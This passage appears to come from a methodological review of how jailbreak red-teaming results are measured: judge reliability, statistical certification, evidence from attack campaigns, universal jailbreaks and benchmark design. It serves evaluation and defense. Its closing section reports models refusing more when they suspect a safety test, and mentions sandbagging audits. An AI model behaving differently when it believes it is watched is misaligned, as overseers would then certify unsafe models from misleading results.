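A reversal of this kind appeared in a 2024 jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which used two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared more vulnerable. These models are now old, and the figures alone don't show which judge was more accurate.

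### Eight judges on identical responses

Many red-teaming studies don't state what their judge is supposed to detect, so the choice of judge often determines what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, 18 left it to the judge model, and 23 gave none, with some overlap between these groups.

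To measure how much this matters, they applied eight judges from these papers to the same 2,080 responses, which came from using two attacks on two models (Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) with 520 harmful requests. One attack was GCG, which searches for an adversarial suffix, and the other suppresses refusal by altering the model's internal activations. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 GCG responses under a written criterion and found 48 harmful. The table compares the judges on the GCG responses.

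| Judge | Llama 2 rate | Llama 3 rate | Missed, of 48 harmful | False alarms, of 992 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
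| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The measured rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, a factor of four. A judge can produce a rate close to the human one and still be unreliable. The GPT-4o judge that gave scores without stated criteria matched the overall human rate of 4.6% exactly, but only because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancelled out. Its errors might not cancel out on responses to a different attack.

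The two models were about equally vulnerable according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look more robust than the other model (1.9% against 4.4%), while OpenAI Moderation made it look less robust (7.7% against 3.5%). Only the difference under OpenAI Moderation was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The two judges erred for different reasons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses but only five of Llama 2's 22. Of the 16 it missed from Llama 3, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation, which scored each response without the request, flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama 3 and 11 from Llama 2. Most of the 34 were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

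Correcting both models' results with the HarmBench classifier's pooled error rates would make the first comparison worse. The corrected rates are 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3, so the false gap grows from 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points. Using separate error rates for each model removes the gap.

The cutoff for counting a judge's score as a success also affects the measured success rate. When GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5 without criteria, the rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or more, but 1.3% counting only the maximum score. Some published studies use the stricter rule.

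Some of these disagreements reflect different definitions of harm or different readings of a response, rather than errors. OpenAI Moderation didn't flag fake news because it has no category for misinformation. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged the story for violence and two others treated it as parody. The human labels can't settle such cases for everyone because they come from one person applying one criterion, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

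Larger differences persisted when the judge changed. All eight judges gave the activation attack a far higher success rate than GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a keyword judge and a language-model judge gave different absolute rates but ranked 79 models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Closely ranked models could still swap places. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that four judges, applied to the same stored responses, agreed on the direction of an attack's effect but not on the absolute rates. The choice of judge is therefore fairly unlikely to explain a large difference, but it may produce a difference of a few points.

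### When judges agree and are wrong

Agreement between judges is reassuring only if they don't share weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. For some requests the judges were almost unanimous but still disagreed with the human labels, and averaging their scores didn't solve the problem.

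The judges' accuracy also depended on the combination of model and attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

These figures make judges look worse than they usually are. To save effort, the researchers had people label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which any judge would classify correctly, and kept the harmless responses that a judge was most likely to misclassify. The "coin flip" in the title therefore describes performance on difficult cases.

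Difficult cases matter most in any-of-*K* scoring because false alarms accumulate over the attempts. In one comparison on Gemma 3 1B, an attack that samples many altered prompts had the highest measured success rate. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people considered harmful, that same attack had the lowest rate. This adjustment accounts for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it didn't flag.

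### Whether the answer is any use

A response can comply fully with a harmful request and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled responses by their intent to comply, so incorrect instructions could count as harmful. Wan and colleagues' criterion varies with the severity of the request. Steps towards a weapon count even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counts only if it is plausible enough to cause harm. Under either approach, the attack success rate is a poor measure of how much an attacker would gain from the answer.

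*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of jailbroken answers directly. The study wrapped 28 jailbreaks around harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly on biology, and compared the accuracy of five Claude models with and without the jailbreaks. Because the questions had known answers, the study didn't need a judge of harmfulness.

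On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy under a jailbreak (20.4 percentage points), and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The loss also varied by task, averaging 21.8% across models on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost an average of 40% under a smaller set of jailbreaks.

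Percentage losses on multiple-choice questions can understate the damage, because some guesses are correct. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that falls from 60% to 40% has lost a third of its accuracy but 57% of its advantage over guessing.

These results affect how to compare success rates between models. Suppose two models each comply with half of all jailbroken requests and would answer 80% of them correctly without a jailbreak. If the first loses 33.1% of its accuracy and the second loses 7.7%, the first answers 27% of requests correctly and the second 37%. A judge that checks only for compliance would report 50% for both. The calculation assumes that a model is as likely to be correct on the requests it answers as it would be on the ones it refuses, which may not be true.

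Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks making capable models less useful to attackers. Their evidence supports this more strongly for short questions than for long tasks. They tested only one family of models, assumed that the accuracy losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones, and measured accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards. To estimate how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, a tester has to measure both compliance and accuracy for the same model and jailbreak.

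### Certificates from an imperfect judge

Turning a certified bound on flagged responses into a limit on harm requires the judge's error rates.

If the tester knows only the true positive rate, there is still a simple upper limit. False positives can only add to the measured rate, so the measured rate is at least TPR · *a*, and

$$a\le\frac{U}{\mathrm{TPR}},$$

where *U* is the certified upper limit. With no flagged responses in 368, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is just under 1%. Suppose people also find that the judge detected 18 of 20 harmful responses. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit on its true positive rate is then 68.3%, and the upper limit on true harm is 0.997% / 0.683, or about 1.5%. Each of these limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with at least 95% confidence.

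The weak point is the source of the 20 harmful responses. A model that almost never fails won't produce enough of them, so the tester has to take them from other models or attacks and assume that the judge detects this model's harmful responses equally well. Without any human labels, a judge's finding of no harmful responses is weak evidence that there were none. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-service transactions in which the judge caught only about a fifth of failure patterns, similarly argues that a reported failure rate of 0% cannot by itself put a limit on the true rate.

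When a judge produces false positives, an upper bound on a model's rate of harmful responses is still correct but may be too high to be useful, while a lower bound can be wrong. A judge with a 2% false positive rate will flag about 2% of a perfectly safe model's responses, so no number of samples is likely to certify that model below 1%. A certificate that a model is harmful at least 2% of the time might rest entirely on false positives.

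Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that allows for both kinds of error. To certify that the true rate is below a threshold *t*, the tester converts the threshold into the rate the judge would report:

$$t'=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,t.$$

For *t* = 5% and a true positive rate of 90%, the converted threshold is 6.4% if the false positive rate is 2%, and 14% if it is 10%. Using the 14% threshold for bare requests would be dangerous if their false positive rate is 2%, because a model with a true attack success rate of 13% would be expected to have a measured rate below 14%.

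The tester then lowers the threshold to allow for chance in the judge's verdicts and in the estimated error rates. With *n* verdicts, and calibration on *h* harmful and *s* harmless responses, the measured rate must fall below

$$t'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{t'(1-t')}{n}+\frac{t^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{h}+\frac{(1-t)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{s}}$$

for a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model at the threshold.

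Suppose a tester has 10,000 verdicts from a judge and 500 human-labeled responses, 25 of them harmful. If the judge's false positive rate is 2%, the measured rate must be below 5.2% to certify the model as safe, which corresponds to a true rate of about 3.6%. With the 500 human labels alone, the observed rate must be below 3.4%, so the judge makes it slightly easier to certify a safe model. If the false positive rate is 10%, the corresponding true rate falls to about 2.1%, and the tester would do better to ignore the 10,000 verdicts because uncertainty about the false positive rate outweighs the information they add.

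The guarantee is approximate because it relies on a normal approximation. Feng, Shen and colleagues say this may lose precision when failures are rare or the calibration set is very small, and they suggest Clopper-Pearson limits for those cases. They tested the method on toxic comments and ordinary safety data. To work under jailbreaks, it would need a calibration set from the same jailbreak prefixes.

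### Validating the judge by model and prefix

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and jailbreaking method. To do this, a tester can have people label a random sample of responses from each combination of model and prefix, including bare requests, using a written success criterion. The labellers should see the base request without the jailbreak, and should not see the judge's verdict, so that neither the jailbreak nor the verdict influences their labels.

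When harm is rare, most responses in a simple random sample will be plain refusals. It is usually more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged responses separately. If people find that a share *f* of the flagged responses and a share *u* of the unflagged ones are harmful, the true rate is

$$a=\mathrm{ASR}\cdot f+(1-\mathrm{ASR})\cdot u.$$

In the example with a 14% measured rate, 32% of flagged responses and 0.6% of unflagged ones are harmful. Labelling 200 flagged and 400 unflagged responses from a large test would give a standard error of about 0.6 points for the true rate, compared with 0.9 for 600 responses drawn at random. The tester can't skip the unflagged group because it is the only source of information about what the judge misses. Only about two of its 400 responses would be harmful, so an exact interval is safer than the standard error.

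The same labels give both error rates if the tester weights the two groups by their real proportions. At 600 labels per combination, testing five models under four prefix conditions would take 12,000 labels. A tester with a smaller budget could focus on the combinations that decide the main comparison. Choosing the judge, its instructions and its cutoff on a separate set of responses keeps the error rates from looking better on the validation set than they are on the test.

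## How much a test result says about a model

A test result can be weak evidence about a model even when every response is judged correctly. If a jailbreak works about as often on acceptable models as on unsafe ones, its success against a new model barely helps show which kind it is. A good test needs discrimination, meaning that its attacks succeed much more often against an unsafe model than against an acceptable one. An attack success rate measured on only one model is not enough to establish discrimination.

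Kaur expresses discrimination through two probabilities. The chance that a red-teaming procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model is *q*₁, and the chance that it does so from an acceptable model is *q*₀. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result for an unsafe model divided by its probability for an acceptable one. The ratios for a successful and a failed attack are

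$$\Lambda_{\text{success}}=\frac{q_1}{q_0},\qquad \Lambda_{\text{failure}}=\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

A ratio Λ above 1 is evidence of danger, and one below 1 is evidence of safety. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, as the absolute value of log₂ Λ. One bit doubles or halves the odds of danger, and the bits from independent results add.

Suppose *q*₁, the attack success rate against unsafe models, is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1. A failed campaign then has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which is 3.17 bits towards safety. For someone who began with even odds, it lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If *q*₁ stays at 0.9 but *q*₀ is 0.85, a failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 2/3. That is only 0.58 bits towards safety, and it lowers the chance from 50% to 40%. A success in this second case has a ratio of 1.06, or 0.08 bits towards danger, and raises the chance from 50%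 to 51%.

| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Failed campaign, towards safety | Successful campaign, towards danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.32 bits | 0.85 bits |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.66 bits | 3.00 bits |

The procedure in the last row succeeds against unsafe models less than half as often as the one above it, but both its successes and its failures provide more evidence about the model.

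The second row shows that a test can give much stronger evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. Raising *q*₀ from 0.1 to 0.5 removes about a quarter of the evidence from a failure but almost three quarters of the evidence from a success. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) attributes to Righetti the similar point that a model that fails a test of dangerous capabilities is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model may be able to answer biology questions without being able to help a novice build a weapon.

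### Attacks that defeat nearly every model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts found one in every system they tested. Finding one in the next system would do little to distinguish it from the others. The time needed to find one is more informative, and UKTN (2025) reports that it rose from minutes in earlier tests to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

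*q*₀ refers only to acceptable models, so success against every model doesn't prove that *q*₀ is high. If the standard is that no universal jailbreak exists, a confirmed success is enough to show that a system is unsafe, and every system AISI tested was unsafe. If the standard is that a jailbreak must be too slow or costly for most attackers, an expert team may still jailbreak an acceptable model. The tester has to choose the standard before estimating *q*₀.

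Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found much larger differences by running the same 1,500 jailbreaks on four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five subject areas. Of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations guided by experts, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

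If Gemini is the unsafe reference and no jailbreak in the pool would be universal for an acceptable model, one failed random combination provides 0.03 bits and one failed expert combination provides 0.89 bits. Bits from similar combinations overlap, so adding them would overcount. Timm and colleagues correct for redundant jailbreaks when they estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak. Their test clearly separates the four models, but it doesn't show that the best two are acceptable, because it excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

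Individual prompts also differ in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight benchmarks with a method from educational testing. If *P* is the chance that a model of a given safety level passes a prompt, and *a* measures how sharply that chance changes with safety, the prompt's information is

$$I=a^2P(1-P).$$

A prompt that a model passes 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information about the model as one it passes half the time, if both prompts have the same discrimination (*a*), meaning they separate safer models from less safe ones equally sharply. Within every benchmark, *a* varied about tenfold between prompts. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on one set of 1,000 prompts, so most of those prompts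 contribute little to ranking the models.

This kind of discrimination separates existing models by whatever the benchmark rewards. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models that did well on two of the harmful-request benchmarks tended to refuse more benign requests, so a prompt that discriminates well may mainly separate strict models from lenient ones. They also removed prompts that every model passed or every model failed. Removing these makes sense for ranking those models, but a prompt they all pass could still expose a more dangerous model later.

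### Positive controls

To estimate *q*₁, a tester needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes one kind, a model trained to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers know that the capability is there, so they can check whether a method elicits it. Kaur finds that laboratories often build reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

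A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate of *q*₁. If a procedure succeeds against nine of ten unsafe models, the 95% interval for *q*₁ is 55.5% to 99.7%. With *q*₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign could then provide between 1.0 and 8.5 bits of evidence. The range is wide because the evidence from a failure grows without limit as *q*₁ approaches 1. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models in an exercise on detecting deliberate underperformance, and acknowledges that this was too few to estimate detection rates.

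The control must also resemble the model under test. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training, using two copies of each model and a different order of examples for each copy. In 67% of these pairs, the same jailbreak template, out of 91 tested, was the most effective on both copies. This was true of only 27% of pairs whose base models were pretrained on the same data with different random seeds.

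A single jailbreak's *q*₁ may therefore transfer poorly even between models with the same training data. An average over many jailbreaks should transfer better. The tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another pretraining run on the same data only about 7% less often. A developer can avoid much of the problem by building the control from the same base model as the target. The largest models in this study had one billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models.

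Estimating *q*₀ is harder because the tester needs models known to be acceptable, which is what the test is supposed to establish. Kaur suggests setting an upper limit on *q*₀, which gives a lower limit on the evidence. If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is at most 0.5, a failure provides at least 2.32 bits of evidence.

Kaur's rates for campaigns are illustrative and were not measured from any real procedure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how two reviewers tried to weigh real evaluations in a similar way. They found that the method forced them to examine the evidence carefully, but that the resulting numbers were not directly useful.

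### What counts as one trial

Bits of evidence add up only across independent trials, and an adaptive campaign of a hundred probes is one trial. At rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a failed campaign provides 3.17 bits, but counting each probe as a trial would wrongly give 317. To run a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

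Five independent failed campaigns would provide 15.85 bits of evidence. But campaigns by the same team may miss the same weaknesses. Suppose 5% of unsafe models resist everything this team tries, while the average *q*₁ is still 0.9. An unsafe model then survives all five campaigns about 5% of the time, compared with 59% for an acceptable model. The five failures therefore provide only 3.6 bits, and more campaigns by the same team cannot reduce that 5%.

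Testers must also decide how to count attempts they cannot score, such as calls that return an error or responses the provider blocks. *Agentic Security* (2026), which reviews AI tools for penetration testing, finds that testing software routinely records these as failed attacks. If this happens in 30% of campaigns that would have succeeded against an unsafe model, the effective *q*₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.63. With *q*₀ still at 0.1, a recorded failure provides 1.28 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

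### Clean results and rare harms

For a fixed list of independent prompts, each prompt is one trial, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the two harm rates under comparison. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on *n* prompts is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Kaur compares an unsafe rate with an acceptable rate half as large. The table shows the results for 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark.

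| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Unsafe model passes | Acceptable model passes | Evidence from a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 3.78 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.38 bits |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.04 bits |

Kaur defines the false-certification probability as the chance that an unsafe model passes the test. A model that gives harmful responses 1% of the time almost never passes, so a clean result lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 7%. A model with a 0.1% rate passes 59% of the time, so a clean result lowers that probability only from 50% to 44%. The upper confidence limit on the harm rate is the same in all three rows, but the strength of the evidence differs a hundredfold.

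The evidence also depends on the acceptable rate. With an unsafe rate of 1%, lowering the acceptable rate from 0.5% to 0.01% raises the evidence in the first row from 3.78 to 7.46 bits. But with an unsafe rate of 0.1%, even a comparison with a perfectly safe model yields only 0.75 bits, because the unsafe model passes so often.

A pass rule that allows no harmful responses can also be too strict. In the first row, the acceptable model fails such a rule 93% of the time. One harmful response in 520 is 2.77 bits of evidence for the acceptable model here, because the unsafe model would typically give about five. The evidence favours the unsafe model only when there are four or more harmful responses. In the second row, a single harmful response is already 0.63 bits of evidence for the unsafe model.

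The number of prompts needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, a clean result must then shift the odds by a factor of 100. If the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, as in Kaur, this takes 915 prompts at an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Below a rate of about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean prompts would shift the odds by less than a factor of two. Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for harms that may be this rare.

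### Detecting a difference between two models

Comparing two models usually takes more prompts than certifying one. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of prompts per model is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For 80% power and a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, *z*_α is 1.645 and *z*_β is 0.842. Detecting a fall in the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 for a two-sided test. With 520 prompts per model, Kaur estimates the power at 22.6%. The two models would typically give about five and three harmful responses, and chance could easily produce that difference.

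Detecting larger differences takes far fewer prompts. *GuidedBench* (2025) reports more than 90% power to detect gaps of over 10 percentage points between jailbreak methods with 200 cases. For simple yes-or-no verdicts on separate samples of 200, power depends on the success rates being compared. A two-sided test has about 92% power to distinguish 5% from 15%, but only about 52% to distinguish 45% from 55%.

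Sending both models the same prompts can increase statistical power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between the models on each prompt, because some prompts are hard for both and this shared variation cancels out. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.3, the number of prompts needed would fall from 3,679 to about 2,640.

### When many requests share a prefix

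All these calculations assume independent prompts, but a jailbreak test often puts the same prefix before many requests. If the prefix works unusually well or badly on a model, those requests tend to succeed or fail together. The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, applies here too, with *m* as the number of requests per prefix. With 25 requests per prefix and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. The 3,679 prompts for comparing two models would then become about 12,500 if each model received its own set of prefixes.

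Each additional request per prefix adds less information than the one before. If all 520 requests share one prefix and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is 9.8, and it would stay below 10 however many requests were added. This correction applies when the tester wants to draw conclusions about other prefixes of the same kind. If the claim is only about that one prefix, sharing it does not reduce the effective sample size.

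Measured correlations can be well above 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much precision as 407 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark, equivalent to losing about 89% of the sample.

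Clustering also makes false certification more likely. Suppose a model's average harm rate is 1%, and 500 prompts come in 20 groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within groups. If the groups' harm rates follow a beta distribution, the model passes the test with no harmful responses 8.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for independent prompts. With the same correlation at both rates, a clean result provides 1.8 bits of evidence for an acceptable rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, down from 3.6 bits for independent prompts. Using the effective sample size of 147 in the formula for independent prompts would give a pass rate of 23%, which greatly overstates the problem in this case.

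The design effect can be the wrong correction when two models receive the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* points out that sharing prompts makes the comparison more precise, because each prompt affects both models. The gain is smaller when jailbreaks suit one model and not the other, which Chang and colleagues found even for models with the same training data. The difference between the models then varies from prefix to prefix, so a tester should use Miller's clustered version of the paired analysis.

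### Models that recognise a test

An unsafe model that behaves safely when it detects a test has a lower *q*₁ than the value measured on the positive control. If *q*₁ is 0.9 on the control but the target detects half of the campaigns and behaves safely in those, its real *q*₁ is 0.45. With *q*₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign then gives 0.71 bits of evidence that the target is safe, instead of 3.17.

Some models behave more safely when they mention being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled responses from Qwen3-32B to 55 adversarial requests, chosen because the model's reasoning often mentioned a possible test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning treated the request as a capability test, and 79.8% when its reasoning treated the request as a safety test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark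 that includes simulated robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it mentioned a possible test and 39% of those where it did not.

These comparisons don't show that the suspicion caused the caution, because a blatantly harmful request may cause both. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, which changed how often it complied, but their paper is inconsistent about whether it complied more or less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. One study found that awareness had little causal effect in open-weight models, while another found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more. A test would overstate the danger if the model complied more readily because it believed that nothing real was at stake, a possibility that Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently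 During Tests?*.

Testers can look for signs of such behaviour and use the same likelihood ratios to weigh what they find. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the system prompt to tell models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They then checked for improbable results, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this check flagged 90% of runs in which the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest harm category, but 35% of runs in which it applied to every prompt. A result with no flag therefore provides 3.17 bits of evidence against selective caution but only 0.47 bits against uniform caution. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the uniform cases. All of these models were following a prompt, and a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch.

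## Designing a test distribution for comparing models

An attack success rate is only useful for comparing models if a model that answers a test request has done something wrong. Some widely used requests don't meet that condition. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks using 160 requests they wrote, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that large providers' usage policies restrict. Chouldechova and colleagues audited these requests. Without any jailbreak, and with one response per request, the measured attack success rate was already 31% for Llama 2 7B and 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, it reached 80% to 94%.

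### Requests that a model may answer

The requests suggest that such rates do not mean the models were very unsafe. The adult-content category includes questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these would not break a provider's policy on any reasonable reading.

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. That policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials for specific demographic groups. Complying would clearly break the policy for only one request, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Seven requests were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

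Many of the ten prompts ask whether the model can do something the policy prohibits, without asking it to do so. A model that answers yes has not broken the policy, and its answer is a poor guide to what it would do if asked. In one borderline case, the prompt asks whether the model can provide persuasive scripts for calling constituents, and Llama 3 replied with a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name, office and district. The model refused the one request that clearly broke the policy. Chu and colleagues had noted that success rates in this category exceeded 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

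Harmless requests can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 30 of a test's 100 requests are harmless. Model A answers all 30 and complies with 10% of the other 70, for a measured rate of 37%. Model B answers 15 of the harmless requests and complies with 20% of the harmful ones, for a measured rate of 29%. B looks safer because it answers fewer harmless requests, although it complies with harmful ones twice as often. The harmless requests also hide part of a jailbreak's effect on A, because A already answers them all. If a jailbreak raised A's compliance with the harmful requests from 10% to 60%, its measured rate would rise by 35 points instead of 50.

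It is better to audit the requests before collecting any responses than to drop every request that most models answer, which would also remove harmful requests that most models wrongly answer. For each request, a reviewer names the rule that a full answer would break, and removes the request if there isn't one. Requests on which reviewers disagree can form a separate group with its own attack success rate.

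### Linking the test to real use

Even valid requests may differ from those a model receives in use. Let *Q* be the test distribution, *P* the distribution of inputs in use, and *h* the probability that an input leads to a harmful response. As Kaur's example of an untested region showed, a bound on harm under *Q* says nothing about *P* without an assumption that links the two. One possible assumption is that no input is more than *w* times as likely in use as in the test. It follows that

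$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[h]\le w\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h].$$

If a certificate limits the rate under *Q* to 1% and *w* is 5, the rate in use is at most 5%. Inputs that the test leaves out entirely need separate treatment, because no finite *w* covers them. If they make up a share ε of real use and the assumption holds for the rest, the limit becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,w\,U+\varepsilon,$$

where *U* is the certified limit. With 2% of real inputs missing from the test, the limit rises from 5% to 6.9%. Drawing more samples from *Q* cannot reduce the 2 points that come from the missing inputs.

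A tester needs a sample of real inputs to judge whether such an assumption is plausible. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On a measure based on word frequencies, benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to real queries. With sentence embeddings, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic.

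This result shows little about how well the existing benchmarks represent real attacks. Most people don't ask chatbots for anything harmful, so even a perfect sample of real attacks would look very different from ordinary queries. Kaur acknowledges this limit and knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic. Kaur considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks.

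Kaur also calls the two benchmarks partly redundant, but the evidence for this is weak. On two measures of the distance between distributions, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as they were from ordinary traffic (0.014 to 0.020). These measures also compare the text of the requests, not their harm rates, and two sets of requests can be similar in one and very different in the other.

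### Requests and attacks that favour one model

A model's results can depend on who wrote the test. For each scenario in C3LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large each wrote five questions about each of ten people or books. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and randomly chose 20 of the remaining groups of five questions. If duplicates were equally common among the three models' questions, about two thirds of the final questions came from DeepSeek-R1 or Mistral-Large. These two were also among the six models tested, and they had the highest measured risk.

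DeepSeek and Mistral may be less safe than the others. But a model may also follow questions in its own style more easily, or be more likely to answer the kind of question it did not refuse to write. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole difference from Claude Sonnet 4, whose median rate in cybercrime was more than 30 points lower than either model's under every distribution. They could more easily explain a small difference, such as the one between Mistral and Llama on target-ended paths in cybercrime, where the medians were 34 and 29 harmful conversations in 50.

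Wang and colleagues sent every question to each model separately as a baseline, so they could check for this effect by splitting those results by author. Let *R*<sub>DM</sub> be DeepSeek's harmful-response rate on Mistral's questions, and define the other three rates in the same way. The average advantage of a model's own questions in eliciting harm is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(R_{DD}-R_{DM})+(R_{MM}-R_{MD})\bigr].$$

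Suppose DeepSeek fails on 40% of its own questions and 30% of Mistral's, while Mistral fails on 45% of its own and 35% of DeepSeek's. Each model fails on 10 percentage points more of its own questions than of the other's, so the average effect of authorship is 10 points. If one model's questions are harder for both models by the same amount, averaging the two gaps cancels out that difference.

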